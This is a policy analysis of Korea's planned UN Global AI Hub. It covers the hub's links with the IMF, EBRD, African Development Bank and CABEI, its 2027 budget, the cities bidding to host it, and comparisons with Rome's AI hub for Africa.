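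Commercial influence is the more likely problem. Cha Ji-ho told Asia Business Daily that designing global standards together with UN agencies would "create opportunities for Korean AI companies". It probably would, because standards always suit some products better than others, and a company whose engineers work near the people writing them has an advantage. Formal ITU standards go through a process in which all member states can object. A guideline or sample contract from the hub might not go through such a process, though a small country's health ministry could well treat it as the UN's official advice. Publishing drafts and inviting comments from companies and governments elsewhere would deal with much of this problem.

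Kim Dong-hwan, the head of 42Maru and a supporter of the project, warns in 전자신문's *[AI와 디지털전환] 유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'* (2026) that the hub could remain a mere diplomatic symbol if it has no connection to Korean industry. He expects people to judge it by whether it solves real social problems, and he proposes a separate route for Korean companies to take part in its projects and enter international public markets. That might well keep the hub busy, but it would also give other countries good reason to see it as an office for promoting Korean exports. The agencies, which have to work with all of those countries, would then have good reason to limit their involvement. If their products are as good as Kim believes, Korean companies would still get plenty of work from a hub that invited bids from anywhere, including from companies in the countries where it runs its trials.

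His fear that the hub could be an empty symbol is reasonable, though. In May, when the hub had no staff or projects, Korean officials told Asia Business Daily that it showed Korea was ready to move beyond being one of the world's top three AI powers. The working groups were supposed to turn the vision into a plan in phases, but six months later neither the government nor the agencies appear to have published one. If the call for sites goes out before the plan, Korean cities will bid for a campus without knowing whether it needs laboratories, a data centre or only a floor of offices.

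## The EBRD, the IMF and the African and Central American banks

In April Koo had not yet asked the IMF and the EBRD to take part. The IMF signed a letter of intent in October. The EBRD joined the May declaration and discussed a hub with Korea, but neither side appears to have announced a signed agreement by early December. The African Development Bank and the Central American Bank for Economic Integration (CABEI) also became part of the plan, although press reports of Koo's April statement did not name them.

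| Institution | Joined the May declaration? | Furthest known step by early December 2026 | AI office in Korea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | No | Letter of intent, 17 October | None announced |
| EBRD | Yes | Talks about a hub | None announced |
| African Development Bank | No | Letter of intent, 9 September | None announced |
| CABEI | Yes | The declaration itself | None announced, but it has a general office in Seoul |

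### The IMF's letter

Korea was helping to pay for the IMF's training of officials in poorer countries before the two sides discussed a hub. On 19 March 2026, the IMF's second-in-command, Dan Katz, thanked Koo in Seoul for this funding and asked for closer cooperation, according to Financial News' *Koo Yun-cheol meets IMF first deputy managing director* (2026). Koo promised more support, including on AI and digital technology.

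When Koo met Kristalina Georgieva in Washington on 17 April, he told her that the Global AI Hub would be at the centre of Korea's work on AI skills in vulnerable countries. Georgieva was interested and agreed to explore closer cooperation, but Asia Economy mentions no signed document.

Exactly six months later, Georgieva signed a letter of intent with Koo's successor, Lee Hyoung-il, in Bangkok, where the IMF and the World Bank were holding their annual meetings. 손 (2026), in *IMF 총재 “한국 정책조합 적절”…한-IMF 글로벌 AI 허브 협력 강화*, says the letter concerns the Global AI Hub and continued partnership between Korea and the IMF in "capacity development", the IMF's term for training and technical advice.

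The second subject is the older cooperation that Katz praised in March, so the hub is the new part. What the IMF would do there is unclear, partly because Korean officials have used the hub's name for more than one plan. The IMF could send staff to the agencies' centre, run its own courses in Korea or occasionally lend teachers. Three days after the signing, Lee spoke in Seoul about a hub for the centres of six development banks. The IMF isn't a development bank, so it probably isn't part of that plan.

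In Bangkok, Georgieva also spoke favourably of Korea's monetary and fiscal policy. This is normal, because the IMF reviews the economies of all its members, including those that fund its training. But if an IMF office opens in Korea, the staff who review Korea's economy should have no stake in the office's budget.

### Why an AI hub suits the IMF less

Korea's history shows how the IMF lends. In late 1997, Korean banks and companies could not renew their short-term foreign debts, and the central bank was running out of dollars. The IMF agreed to lend about $21 billion, which went into the country's reserves so that it could meet its foreign payments. In return, the government agreed to raise interest rates, close failing banks and open its markets further. Korea finished repaying the loan in 2001, ahead of schedule.

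The loan did not pay for a project such as a water system or a set of clinics, so there was no design for an AI specialist to improve and no later tender for a pilot to prepare for. The World Bank's centre in Songdo and the ADB's planned one both rely on such projects, but an IMF hub would have no project loans to work with.

Training suits the IMF better. Its main contacts are finance ministries, tax offices and central banks, which hold a lot of digital records. Korea has required companies to issue electronic tax invoices since 2011, so its tax office can compare the sales a company reports with the purchases its customers claim. If the customers claim twice as much as the company reports, the tax office should find out why. Software can rank thousands of such mismatches by how likely they are to be fraud. A course in Korea could teach foreign tax officials how to use this software and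 when to distrust its results.

Not every country needs this. In April, Koo represented 15 countries on the IMF's steering committee, including Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people. Tuvalu's tax office may benefit more from a well-kept spreadsheet than from AI.

Koo's written statement to the committee, *Statement by Mr. Koo* (2026), does not mention a hub but contains arguments for and against one. Koo argued that the IMF's strength is considering AI together with jobs, public finances and financial stability, and turning the result into advice for each country. He also wanted its training to be closely tied to its reviews and loans. This counts against a separate office in Korea, because the teams that review countries and negotiate loans work mainly from Washington. But Koo called for more varied and stable funding for training, which Korea could provide without an office. The omission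 of the hub means little, since Koo was writing on behalf of 14 other governments too.

The IMF already has regional training centres, including in Singapore and New Delhi. A centre in Korea would need a speciality that those lack, and AI in tax and customs offices would be a reasonable choice. Korea could first test demand by sponsoring a course at the Singapore centre.

### The EBRD is still talking

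An AI hub would be more useful to the EBRD, because the bank finances projects. It says it has invested more than €220 billion in over 7,800 projects, an average of about €28 million each. Most of the money goes to private companies, since the bank's founding agreement limits the state sector's share to 40%. The hub's clients would therefore differ from those in Songdo. If a Moroccan fruit exporter asked the bank to finance a new packing line, for example, the hub's staff could check whether a camera system that spots damaged fruit was worth its price.

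Korean suppliers would find it harder to sell to some of the EBRD's clients. Poland and Romania belong to the European Union, so an AI system for a hospital there has to comply with the EU's AI Act, wherever its maker is. A hub could help a Korean company understand those rules, but a Romanian hospital might prefer a supplier that already follows them.

Korea's written statement to the EBRD's 2026 annual meeting in Latvia invited all members to "join and support" its AI Basic Society initiative, but did not ask for a hub (EBRD, 2026). Lee Hyoung-il later presented the same idea at the World Bank's summit. A government can support the initiative without helping to set up an office. The statement's other two points about economic governance were that privatisation takes more than a change of owner, as Korea had learned in the late 1990s, and that reforms depend on a capable state.

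The only sign of direct talks about a hub comes from PulseAugur's *South Korea partners with EBRD to launch AI Hub*. PulseAugur is a news aggregator, and an AI model wrote its summary from a single social media post by Infomax, a Korean financial news service. According to the post, Vice Finance Minister Heo Jang met the EBRD's first vice-president to discuss establishing a "Korea-EBRD AI Hub" and asked for more Korean participation in the bank's infrastructure projects. The post gives no date. It also mentions no agreement, so the headline is misleading.

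The name suggests that Korea wants a bank hub with the EBRD, not just the EBRD's support for the UN agencies' centre. In September, *한국 AI 기술, 아프리카 진출길 넓힌다…AfDB에 'AI 허브' 구축* (김, 2026) still listed the EBRD among the banks with which the government was pursuing cooperation on AI hubs. Both sides are interested, but no agreement is known to have been signed.

### The Korea–Africa hub

The African Development Bank took no part in the May declaration, but by September it had signed more than the EBRD. On 9 September in Seoul, its president, Sidi Ould Tah, and Koo signed a letter of intent for a Korea–Africa AI hub. They were attending the eighth ministerial conference of Korea-Africa Economic Cooperation (KOAFEC), a partnership that began in 2006. The conference's theme was AI and digital infrastructure, and it drew ministers and other representatives from 45 African countries.

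The hub's three main tasks, according to the bank's release on allAfrica, are to help build AI into projects the bank finances, spread knowledge between Korean and African partners, and look for new investments in infrastructure and innovative companies. The first is almost the same as the task of the ADB's centre. The third goes further, because staff who look for investments need to know which companies could repay a loan or attract a shareholder, as well as which software works.

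Sources disagree about where the African Development Bank's hub will be. 김 reports that the government will set it up at the bank, which has its headquarters in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire. The bank expects the hub to be in Korea, which is more likely to be right. In October Lee also described the development banks' AI centres as being in Korea. A few staff in Abidjan would still be useful, because many of the bank's project teams work there.

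The bank says Korean public and private institutions will fund the hub, but neither side has published an amount. Private money could make the hub larger, but if a Korean cloud company helps pay for it, an African ministry that asks the hub which cloud service to buy will have reason to doubt the answer. The hub could publish a list of its donors and keep them out of any advice on products they sell.

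The letter sets no opening date for the hub. The two sides plan to review progress over the next two years and may then give the hub a wider role. 2028 is therefore the natural time to judge it, but they have not published what they will measure. One good test would be whether ministries and companies still use the hub's tools a year after the grants for those tools end.

The bank signed two smaller letters on AI during the conference, neither of which depends on the hub. One sets up three years of joint research on AI policy and data with KAIST, a Korean science university, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank, Kaist Sign Agreement to Advance Africa's Digital Transformation* (2026). The other is with the National Information Society Agency, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank and Korea's National Information Society Agency Deepen Partnership* (2026). The World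 Bank's centre in Songdo also lists that agency as a partner. If every hub relies on the same few Korean agencies, a shortage of their experts' time could limit the hubs before funding does.

### What twenty years of Korean money paid for

Korea joined the African Development Bank's fund for cheap loans in 1980 and the bank itself in 1982, while Korea was still borrowing from the World Bank. In 2006 it set up the KOAFEC trust fund, to which it had contributed $132.82 million by the end of May 2026. That averages less than $7 million a year, compared with $35 million a year in the current phase of Korea's main fund at the World Bank. But KOAFEC is still the African bank's largest active trust fund financed by a single country, so Korea gets a prominent place there for a fairly small sum.

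About $50 million of the fund went to technical assistance and project preparation. The bank reports that this money helped to finance more than 40 operations worth over $6 billion in total. Preparation means the surveys, engineering designs and environmental studies that a lender needs before it can approve a power line or a road. For infrastructure, it often costs 5 to 10% of the project. Korea's share was much smaller:

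$50 million ÷ $6,000 million ≈ 0.8%

So Korea probably paid for only a small part of the preparation, and many of the projects might have gone ahead without Korean money. A small grant can still be decisive if it pays for the one study a loan still needs, but the bank's totals do not show how often that happened. The bank also credits KOAFEC with supporting more than 1,300 start-ups and entrepreneurs and contributing to more than 5,000 jobs, though that contribution could range from paying a salary to running a workshop.

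The September conference approved 13 new projects for the fund, in fields including farming, health and AI. Korean AI and digital organisations will take part as partners, according to 김. The participants also adopted a joint declaration and planned to follow it with an action plan for 2027 and 2028.

The most concrete AI scheme from the conference already has an office. The trust fund will pay for cloud vouchers, which give African start-ups computing time and technical help from Korean companies. Elice Group will provide the cloud service, and two other Korean companies will develop products with the start-ups. The government also plans to help Korean and African companies set up joint ventures.

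A one-off voucher would suit a start-up in Rwanda, for example, that wants to recognise cassava disease in phone photos. It may need powerful chips for a few weeks to train its model, and could then run a small version on farmers' phones at little cost. But a company whose product needs the cloud every day will have to start paying when its voucher runs out. Switching providers is fairly easy if it has used standard graphics chips, but can be harder with the specialised AI chips that the scheme also offers, because developers often have to adapt software to each maker's design. The office should explain this before a start-up chooses its chips. The fund could also let some start-ups spend their vouchers at African data centres.

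Ould Tah raised a similar concern about minerals. At a press conference with Koo, he said that Africa did not want to remain "a supplier of raw materials" and wanted to process them itself, according to allAfrica's *South Korea, Africa Pledge Deeper Ai Partnership to Accelerate Continent's Digital Transformation* (2026). In AI, the equivalent would be African companies supplying data and customers while Korean companies sell the computing and own the models. The joint ventures could help avoid this if the African partners hold real shares in them.

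The bank estimates that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's output by 2035, nearly a third of current output, but only with heavy investment in networks, computing, data and skills. A hub can advise on such investment and train people, but it cannot pay for much of it. The estimate therefore helps explain the bank's interest in AI, but it is not a forecast of what the hub will achieve.

Some of Korea's AI work in Africa will not need the hub. During the conference, Koo reviewed progress on a technical college in Tanzania for AI, robotics and data analysis, the first pilot of Korea's "K-AI package". Korea is supplying the equipment, network and curriculum together. The hub's staff could learn a lot from the college's results, especially whether its graduates find work in Tanzania.

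### CABEI has an office but no known AI hub

CABEI is a development bank that Central American countries founded in 1960 to support the region's development and economic integration. Jang reports in *Central American Bank for Economic Integration Establishes Regional Offices* that it decided in 2020 to open offices in Korea, Taiwan and Spain. The Korean office opened in 2022 in Yeouido, Seoul's financial district, and its work includes promoting investment. Lim calls it a foothold for Korean companies entering Central America in *'Central American Bank for Economic Integration' Nesting in Yeouido, Seoul*.

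Neither Korea nor CABEI appears to have announced a signed agreement for an AI hub. CABEI was one of the five development banks in the May declaration, and in September Kim named it as a partner in the government's network of hubs, along with the World Bank, the ADB, the IDB and the EBRD. The African Development Bank then became the sixth, which almost certainly explains why Lee spoke of six banks, as The Korea Herald reported in October. He said the planned hub would bring together "their AI cooperation centers", which implies that CABEI will have one. But he was describing a plan, and the EBRD had no known agreement for a centre either.

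CABEI could start more cheaply than most of the others, by adding two or three AI specialists to its Seoul office. It should first agree with the IDB on who will do what, because the two banks share clients. Honduras, for example, borrows from both, and its ministries would gain little from two small teams in Korea offering them the same advice.

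## Choosing a site and paying for the Global AI Hub

At least eight Korean cities and regions want to host the Global AI Hub that Korea is planning with the UN agencies. Some began preparing in the spring of 2026, before they were told how large the hub would be. By early December the government did not appear to have opened the competition to host it. The government's budget proposal for 2027 included enough money to start the hub on a small scale.

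### From 500 million won to 19.5 billion

In April 2026, the National Assembly passed a supplementary budget that included 500 million won for choosing a site, according to 박. That is about $345,000 at 1,450 won to the dollar, which could pay for a study, some site visits and a panel of judges.

The science ministry asked for far more in its budget proposal for 2027. It set aside 19.5 billion won, or about $13.4 million, to set up the hub, as 김 (2026), in *정부, AI중심대학 18곳서 67곳으로 확대… AI 포용 예산 1.17조 편성*, reported on 1 September. This is still a tiny part of what the ministry plans to spend on AI:

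19.5 billion won ÷ 9,400 billion won ≈ 0.2%

The same proposal included 19 billion won for public AI competitions, almost as much as for the hub, and 185 billion won for universities that rebuild their courses around AI.

The share is small because an office for international organisations costs much less than building a Korean AI model that can compete with the world's best, not because the government has lost interest. About half of the 9.4 trillion won is for the chips, data and researchers needed to build that model.

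The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. The AI total stayed at 9.4 trillion won, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*, but that article has no separate figure for the hub. The total is rounded to the nearest 100 billion won, about five times the hub's whole budget, so it would look the same even if the Assembly had removed the hub's funding. That is unlikely, since the president supports the project and his party has a majority, but 19.5 billion won is still only the proposed figure.

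### What the first year could buy

The ministry does not appear to have published a breakdown. Salaries will probably be the largest regular cost, so a rough estimate can start there. Suppose Korea pays for 40 people from the agencies, at $200,000 each a year including allowances and pensions:

40 × $200,000 = $8 million

$13.4 million − $8 million = $5.4 million for everything else

"Everything else" would include offices, computing, the first trials and the agencies' overheads, for which UN bodies usually keep between 7 and 13% of a donor's money. The budget would be tight for a full year. But if the site is chosen in February and the staff arrive in the summer, Korea will pay them for only half of 2027, and $13.4 million would comfortably cover a small start. That is more than twice the $5 million that the ADB proposed for setting up and running its climate hub in Seoul.

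Later years will cost more. Salaries alone for 100 people on the same terms would cost $20 million a year, 50% more than the entire 2027 budget. The exchange rate also affects how many people the ministry can fund, because the UN sets its professional salaries in dollars and the ministry gets its budget in won. If the won fell to 1,600 to the dollar, 19.5 billion won would be worth about $12.2 million, and the lost value would equal the salaries of six of the 40 people.

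A campus would be a separate expense. The government hasn't said who would build it, and large state building projects in Korea usually need a feasibility study before they get any money. The host city may pay part of the cost. In July, Goyang, a city on the north-western edge of Seoul, assigned its task force to prepare financial support for the hub, according to Asia Business Daily's *Min Kyungsun's AI Initiative* (2026). Such offers would save the ministry money but make the hub's full cost harder to see, because part of it would be in a city's accounts.

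Korea may also owe the agencies money outside this budget item. In May a senior official told Asia Business Daily that other countries had offered "enormous contributions" for the hub, far more than Korea. The newspaper names the United States, China, Japan, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India as the rivals. The account comes from Korean officials, who had reason to make the contest sound hard, and it doesn't include a sum for any country. If it is right, the agencies accepted a smaller offer because they liked the plan. They might ask for more once they have staff in Korea, when refusing would embarrass the government.

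Korea's parliament votes the budget one year at a time, while a trial in a clinic or a camp can last two or three years. A multi-year agreement with the agencies would help them recruit good people, because few specialists will leave a permanent job in Geneva for a post with twelve months of funding.

### How the government plans to choose

The science ministry and the National Information Society Agency are in charge of the selection. The ministry plans an open call for proposals from local governments.

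Incheon has given the most detailed timetable. The city expects the call for proposals in December 2026, a deadline in January 2027, and an evaluation and decision around February, according to 김's November article on its bid. In August, Goyang expected a similar schedule, with a decision at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The two cities probably heard this from the same officials, but the ministry appears to have issued no official notice by early December, so the dates could still slip.

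If they hold, cities will have only a few weeks to write their proposals. This favours cities that started early and explains why so many signed agreements with universities and companies before seeing any rules.

The missing rules matter because the ministry will make much of the decision when it writes them. A call of this kind normally lists the judging criteria and the points for each. A city near Seoul will probably win if most of the points are for living conditions and transport, but Daejeon has a good chance if research and test sites count for more.

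It is also unclear how much say the agencies will have in the choice of site. They would have to persuade their staff to move, who will care more about schools and flights than about a mayor's plans. The ministry could invite the agencies to visit two or three shortlisted sites. This might delay the decision by a month, but that would be much better than choosing a site where staff don't want to work.

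### Incheon's bid

Incheon can cite the international organisations it already hosts in support of its bid. On 23 July, Mayor Park Chan-dae met representatives of 15 organisations with offices in Songdo and asked them to back the bid, according to Asia Business Daily's *Incheon City Holds Meeting of International Organization Representatives* (2026). Park said it was rare for a city to have 15 international organisations "within walking distance of each other".

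The first of the 15, a UN centre that trains officials from Asia and the Pacific in information technology, came in 2006. Part of the hub's work would be similar training in AI, so the two could share teachers and classrooms. The World Bank's centre is also in Songdo, so the agencies and at least one bank could easily meet to discuss which trials should get a loan.

Songdo also has more ordinary advantages for foreign staff. Local officials, landlords and schools have dealt with such staff and their families before, and the airport is just across the bridge. A Kenyan epidemiologist, for example, could fly from there to Nairobi with one change of planes.

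Incheon planned to launch a council of companies, universities and public bodies on 16 December to support the bid. It has four working groups:

- one for AI companies
- one for cooperation between industry and universities
- one for trials at public sites, which includes the companies that run the airport and the port
- one for spreading tested technology, which includes the Incheon chamber of commerce and an association that sets telecommunications standards

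For example, the port could be a good place to test software that predicts which food shipments will get stuck in customs. WFP could first run it on last year's records and compare its predictions with what happened. It could then use the software alongside port staff for a few months without acting on its warnings. If the software predicted delays well, the next test would be at a port like Mombasa, where the records and the reasons for delay are different, because a good result in Incheon would show only that the software can work with excellent data.

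The fourth group would help companies turn tested products into standards, attract investment and sell abroad. The UN agencies may see this group as a source of commercial influence, so the city could leave it out of the hub and keep it for its own industrial policy.

Park has described the hub as a UN platform for setting global standards and ethical norms for AI. That goes well beyond the published plan, under which the hub would mostly give advice, share tools and run trials. Bidders commonly exaggerate the hub's role in this way, and local voters may be disappointed if the winner gets only a few floors of offices.

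### The other contenders

Besides Incheon, five contenders have given reasons why they should host the hub.

| Contender | Main attraction | Offices or land on offer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daejeon | National laboratories and KAIST | No building named | Distance from embassies and the main airport |
| Busan | Port, finance and conferences | Offices in 2027, a permanent site by 2030 | Farthest from Seoul |
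| Goyang | Large convention centre, fast trains to Seoul | Space in the convention centre at once | Technology park still unfinished |
| Gwangju | National AI data centre | No building named | Airport, schools and housing |
| Osan | Nearby chip industry | Land in a planned new town | The new town doesn't exist yet |

Daejeon has the best case on research. The city signed an agreement with 36 institutions on 16 November (이, 2026, *허태정시장,‘글로벌 AI 허브’유치 본격 행보*). They include KAIST and national institutes for electronics, energy, biotechnology and measurement. Mayor Heo Tae-jeong wants Daejeon to be the place where people check whether AI solutions work. The measurement institute suits that plan because its staff assess how far instruments can be trusted, and they could help an agency find out how often a diagnostic program is wrong. But Daejeon is only about an hour from Seoul by fast train,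 so a hub elsewhere could also work with these institutes.

Gwangju's data centre is even easier to use from a distance. In May the Gwangju Institute, a local policy research body, proposed making it a shared platform for UN agencies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Gwangju Should Leap Forward as a Hub for International Cooperation*. The centre has more than 2,500 advanced graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, but engineers can send work to it from Songdo or Geneva. The centre is therefore a better reason to give Gwangju the hub's computing contract than to move nine agencies' staff there.

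The institute also made two arguments for basing the staff in Gwangju. The city is known for the May 1980 uprising against military rule, and the institute thinks this history makes it a suitable place for countries to discuss democratic control of AI. The institute also pointed to Gwangju's merger with the surrounding province of South Jeolla, which puts a large city, farms, fishing ports and factories under one government, so an agency could test a tool for ageing farm villages without negotiating with several authorities.

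The hub is supposed to start in 2027, which leaves little time to provide what the institute said Gwangju lacks. The institute wanted better international data connections, more international schools, healthcare and housing, and normal operations at Muan airport, which closed after a crash in December 2024 that killed 179 people.

Busan has the clearest plan for premises. It intends to secure offices in Centum City, a modern business district, that the hub could move into in 2027, and to provide a dedicated site in the district's Unicorn Tower by 2030, according to 권 (2026), in *'글로벌 AI 허브 유치하겠다' 부산시 AI 대전환 전략 발표*. This gives the agencies three years to find out how much space they need. On 28 October the city signed up partners for the bid, including Intel's Korean company, the cloud company Megazone, a university and a bank. The Royal Russell School also joined, which is useful because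 many foreign staff will ask about schools.

Goyang could open even sooner. Its convention centre, KINTEX, already has offices and meeting rooms, and the city says it is 40 minutes from Incheon airport and 18 minutes from Seoul Station, according to Asia Business Daily's *Goyang City to Pursue Hosting of UN Global AI Hub* (2026). A convention centre suits a hub that mostly holds meetings better than a team that handles refugees' records and needs rooms closed to the public. Goyang also promotes "AI for Peace" because it is near the border with North Korea, and it wants to offer courses in AI law with the national training institute for judges. The courses seem more useful to the agencies than the city's location near the border.

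Osan made its announcement on 15 April, seven weeks before local elections. It offered land in Segyo 3, a planned new town, and stressed the chip companies in the area. The hub would need to use chips, but it has no reason to be near the factories that make them. The city also linked the ITU with reducing defects in chip production and the WHO with the medical hardware industry, according to Asia Business Daily's *Osan City Pursues ‘Global AI Hub’ in Segyo 3 New City*. Neither is the agency's main work. Osan seems to have started with its existing industry and then looked for agencies to match.

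박 also lists Uiwang and Gwacheon, two cities just south of Seoul, among those that want the hub, but does not describe their offers. South Chungcheong province has shown interest too, and its officials visited the AI hub in Rome.

### Near Seoul or farther away?

The main argument for the capital region is that it would help recruit the foreign staff the hub depends on. Korean officials said in May that American and European staff had preferred to work in Western countries. People with doubts about Korea will be easier to recruit to a place with direct flights, foreign doctors and a choice of schools. The region also has the embassies, and many of the hub's visitors will be diplomats and foreign officials on short trips. A delegation flying in from Dhaka can reach Songdo or Goyang within an hour of landing, but would need most of another half-day to reach Busan or Gwangju.

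The other regions can reply that this argument will apply to every future institution too. About half of all Koreans live in and around Seoul, on about an eighth of the country's land, and each new institution there makes the next one more likely to follow. President Lee's government has promised to spread growth more evenly. A few dozen UN staff won't do much to achieve that by themselves, but the choice of site would be a visible test of that promise.

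A hub in Daejeon would be closer than one in Songdo to the officials who fund it, because the finance and science ministries are in neighboring Sejong, the administrative city. That would be convenient for Korea but would do little to reassure an agency that worries about depending on its host.

The regions' test sites are a weaker argument for hosting the hub than they seem. South Jeolla has ageing villages and small fishing ports, and some of its problems resemble those of poorer countries, but it also has fast internet, reliable electricity and public health insurance. Much of the hub's field work would have to take place abroad anyway.

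If the hub is to open in 2027, Incheon looks like the safest choice. It has the organisations, the airport and the World Bank's centre, and its weaknesses are mostly political. Busan would be a reasonable second choice because it has a definite plan for premises and its size makes it easier for families to settle. Daejeon would be more attractive if the agencies wanted a laboratory with a few dozen engineers and few visitors. The ministry's criteria, or a large offer of money from one of the cities, could change this ranking.

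Cities could spend too much to win the hub. Goyang's mayor, Min Kyung-sun, expects a "snowball effect" in which the hub attracts other institutions and global companies. Incheon's 15 organisations show that this can happen, but it can take twenty years. When many cities bid for the same project and none knows its value, the winner is often the one that overestimated it most. A city that promises free offices for ten years could end up subsidising 40 people who travel most of the time. The ministry could prevent some of this overspending by publishing the expected number of staff and limiting what cities may offer.

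The government may also be tempted to divide the hub among several cities. Incheon, Busan and Daejeon all have mayors from the president's party, so choosing one will disappoint some of his allies. Dividing the equipment and trials would do little harm, but dividing the staff would be a mistake because a joint hub is meant to bring people from nine agencies together. The staff could be in Songdo, the computing in Gwangju and the accuracy tests in Daejeon. The agencies could later move the computing or the tests without moving anyone's family.

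### The Asia-Pacific AI hub is a separate scheme

Several of these regions are also involved in Korea's similarly named Asia-Pacific AI hub. The joint declaration of the Gyeongju summit provided for an AI centre in Korea, but the scheme's main activity so far is a grant programme for companies and research bodies in Korean regions. It does not need UN staff or an agreement with any agency.

On 7 September, the science ministry and the National IT Industry Promotion Agency opened applications for special AI districts in seven regions, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 아태 AI 특화지구 7곳 확정…지역 거점 '글로벌 실증허브'로*. The regions are:

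- Jeonnam-Gwangju, the merged city and province
- Daegu
- Busan
- North Jeolla
- South Gyeongsang
- North Chungcheong
- Gangwon

The seven eligible regions are all outside the capital region and do not include Incheon or Daejeon. Ulsan and Pohang had both declared an interest in July, but they are not eligible either.

Each district is to receive an average of 2.3 billion won, or about $1.6 million, over two years. In the first year, a public body or manufacturer names a problem, and the organisers match it with Korean and foreign AI companies to work on it. Examples include on-demand self-driving buses and software that tracks a crop from planting to harvest. In the second year, the money helps the companies find customers abroad, get certified under foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act, or settle foreign staff in the region. The scheme favours groups led by a Korean AI company with a foreign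 one as a partner.

The government budgeted 10.5 billion won for the scheme in 2026, an average of 1.5 billion won for each of seven regions, which is consistent with the first-year grants of 1.3 to 2 billion won. It plans to support the scheme until 2030. The ministry was also considering giving the districts lighter regulation, priority access to government chips and visa-free entry for foreign AI specialists.

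The district grants openly support Korean companies that want to export. Busan and Jeonnam-Gwangju are eligible for these grants and also want to host the Global AI Hub, so they could put their export projects in the district and leave those projects out of their offer to the UN agencies.

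## Two precedents: Rome's AI hub and the Green Climate Fund in Songdo

Local governments that want to host the Global AI Hub have to guess how large it will be and what it will bring them. Two earlier cases can improve their guesses. Italy and UNDP opened an AI hub in Rome in June 2025, and since 2013 Songdo has hosted the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries. Rome's hub is more like what Korea is planning, but the Fund has a much longer record.

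### One ministry and one UN agency

The AI Hub for Sustainable Development came out of Italy's G7 presidency. The group's leaders welcomed the idea at their June 2024 summit, and a month later UNDP (2024) published a first report on how the hub might work. The Italian government then approved €5 million a year for it, according to Decode39's *New Italy's AI hub drives sustainable growth in Africa*. The hub opened on 20 June 2025.

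Italy's Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy leads the hub with UNDP. The ministry provides €14.9 million over three years and UNDP gives technical support, according to the Italian government's annual report to parliament, *Relazione sullo stato di attuazione del Piano Mattei* (2026). Italy's funding averages about €5 million a year, less than half of what Korea's science ministry proposed for the Global AI Hub in 2027.

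The hub is not a separate international organisation. OECD's *AI Hub for Sustainable Development*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies the hub as a non-binding project. It opened in UNDP's existing premises in Rome. UNDP's chief digital officer was its first, interim director, and the current director, Keyzom Ngodup Massally, also heads UNDP's digital and AI programmes worldwide. Neither UNDP nor the ministry appears to have published the number of staff.

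This arrangement largely explains the speed. Italy had to reach an agreement with only one agency, which already had an office in the city, while Korea has to reach agreements with up to nine.

It also gives the host a lot of influence. The hub's partner countries are those of the Mattei Plan, the Italian government's strategy for Africa. There were 14 at the launch. In March 2026 Italy added Gabon, Rwanda, Zambia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo to the plan, and the Embassy of Italy in Nairobi now lists the same 18 countries as the hub's partners. Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies, are not among them. Start-ups from other countries do not all seem to be excluded, since one participant works on Luganda, a language of Uganda, which is not a partner either. Still, a UN agency choosing partners by need or demand would probably have chosen different countries.

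### How a start-up gets computing time

Graphics processors (GPUs) are expensive to buy and scarce in Africa. The continent has less than 2% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to the Italian government. The Rome hub gives African start-ups time on GPUs outside Africa and introduces them to European companies.

Founders can start with a chatbot that asks questions for five to eight minutes and then recommends a programme, according to the AI Hub for Sustainable Development's *AskHub* page. The main programme for start-ups is the Compute Accelerator, which first ran from October 2025 to March 2026. It had 20 places for companies with a tested product and an immediate need for computing, and 100 for younger companies that were not ready yet, according to UNDP's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025). Both groups were offered computing, technical mentors and help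 finding staff and partners. The programme received 376 expressions of interest, so nearly one in three could get a place.

A second programme is for companies that build data centres and their power and network connections. It offers business planning, advice on regulation and introductions to governments and lenders. It had 135 applicants, and the hub formed partnerships with ten infrastructure builders, according to Africa Solutions Media Hub.

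For the Compute Accelerator, Cineca, a consortium that runs the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna, supplied 1.5 million GPU hours. Microsoft and Amazon added about $3 million in credits for their clouds. Divided equally, the supercomputer time would come to:

1,500,000 hours ÷ 120 start-ups = 12,500 hours each

Six months is about 4,400 hours, so each start-up could have run nearly three GPUs continuously. That is plenty for adapting an existing model to a local language or a crop disease, but far too little for training a large model from scratch. The 20 readier companies probably needed most of the GPU time.

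It isn't clear how much of the computing time anyone used. In February, when the programme still had weeks to run, Italy's ambassador to Kenya described the hours as "distributed" (Embassy of Italy in Nairobi, *Press Release Nairobi AI Forum 2026*, 2026). In its June report, the Italian government described them as "mobilised". Start-ups can leave much of a supercomputer allocation unused, because software written for a commercial cloud often needs changes before it will run on a supercomputer.

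The amount is modest by Korean standards. The national data centre in Gwangju, with its 2,500 or more GPUs, could supply 1.5 million hours in 25 days if it did nothing else. Korea could therefore match this part of the Rome hub quickly and without moving any UN staff. It would be harder to find start-ups that can use the computing power and customers who will pay for the result.

NextAV, a Tunisian start-up in the Compute Accelerator, shows how the matching can work. It uses AI to sharpen public satellite images. Terna, which runs Italy's electricity grid, was already working with Tunisian start-ups through its own programme, and is now testing whether NextAV's images are good enough for designing and monitoring infrastructure. If they are, an Italian company may buy an African product, whereas Korean officials have mostly talked about Korean companies selling abroad.

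### Half a million start-ups

Three days before the launch, the Italian minister Adolfo Urso promised support for "around 500,000 local startups over the next three years", according to UNDP's *The G7 endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development officially opens in Rome* (2025). The hub's budget made this very unlikely from the start:

€14.9 million ÷ 500,000 ≈ €30 per start-up

After a year the hub counted 130 start-ups in its first group, which matches the 120 accelerator places plus the ten infrastructure builders. The embassy in Nairobi gives a broader count of more than 1,000 "innovators engaged". Even that is 0.2% of the promised number, with a third of the three years gone. The Italian government's 2026 report gives a more believable target for 2028 of up to 15 acceleration programmes that reach thousands of innovators and small companies.

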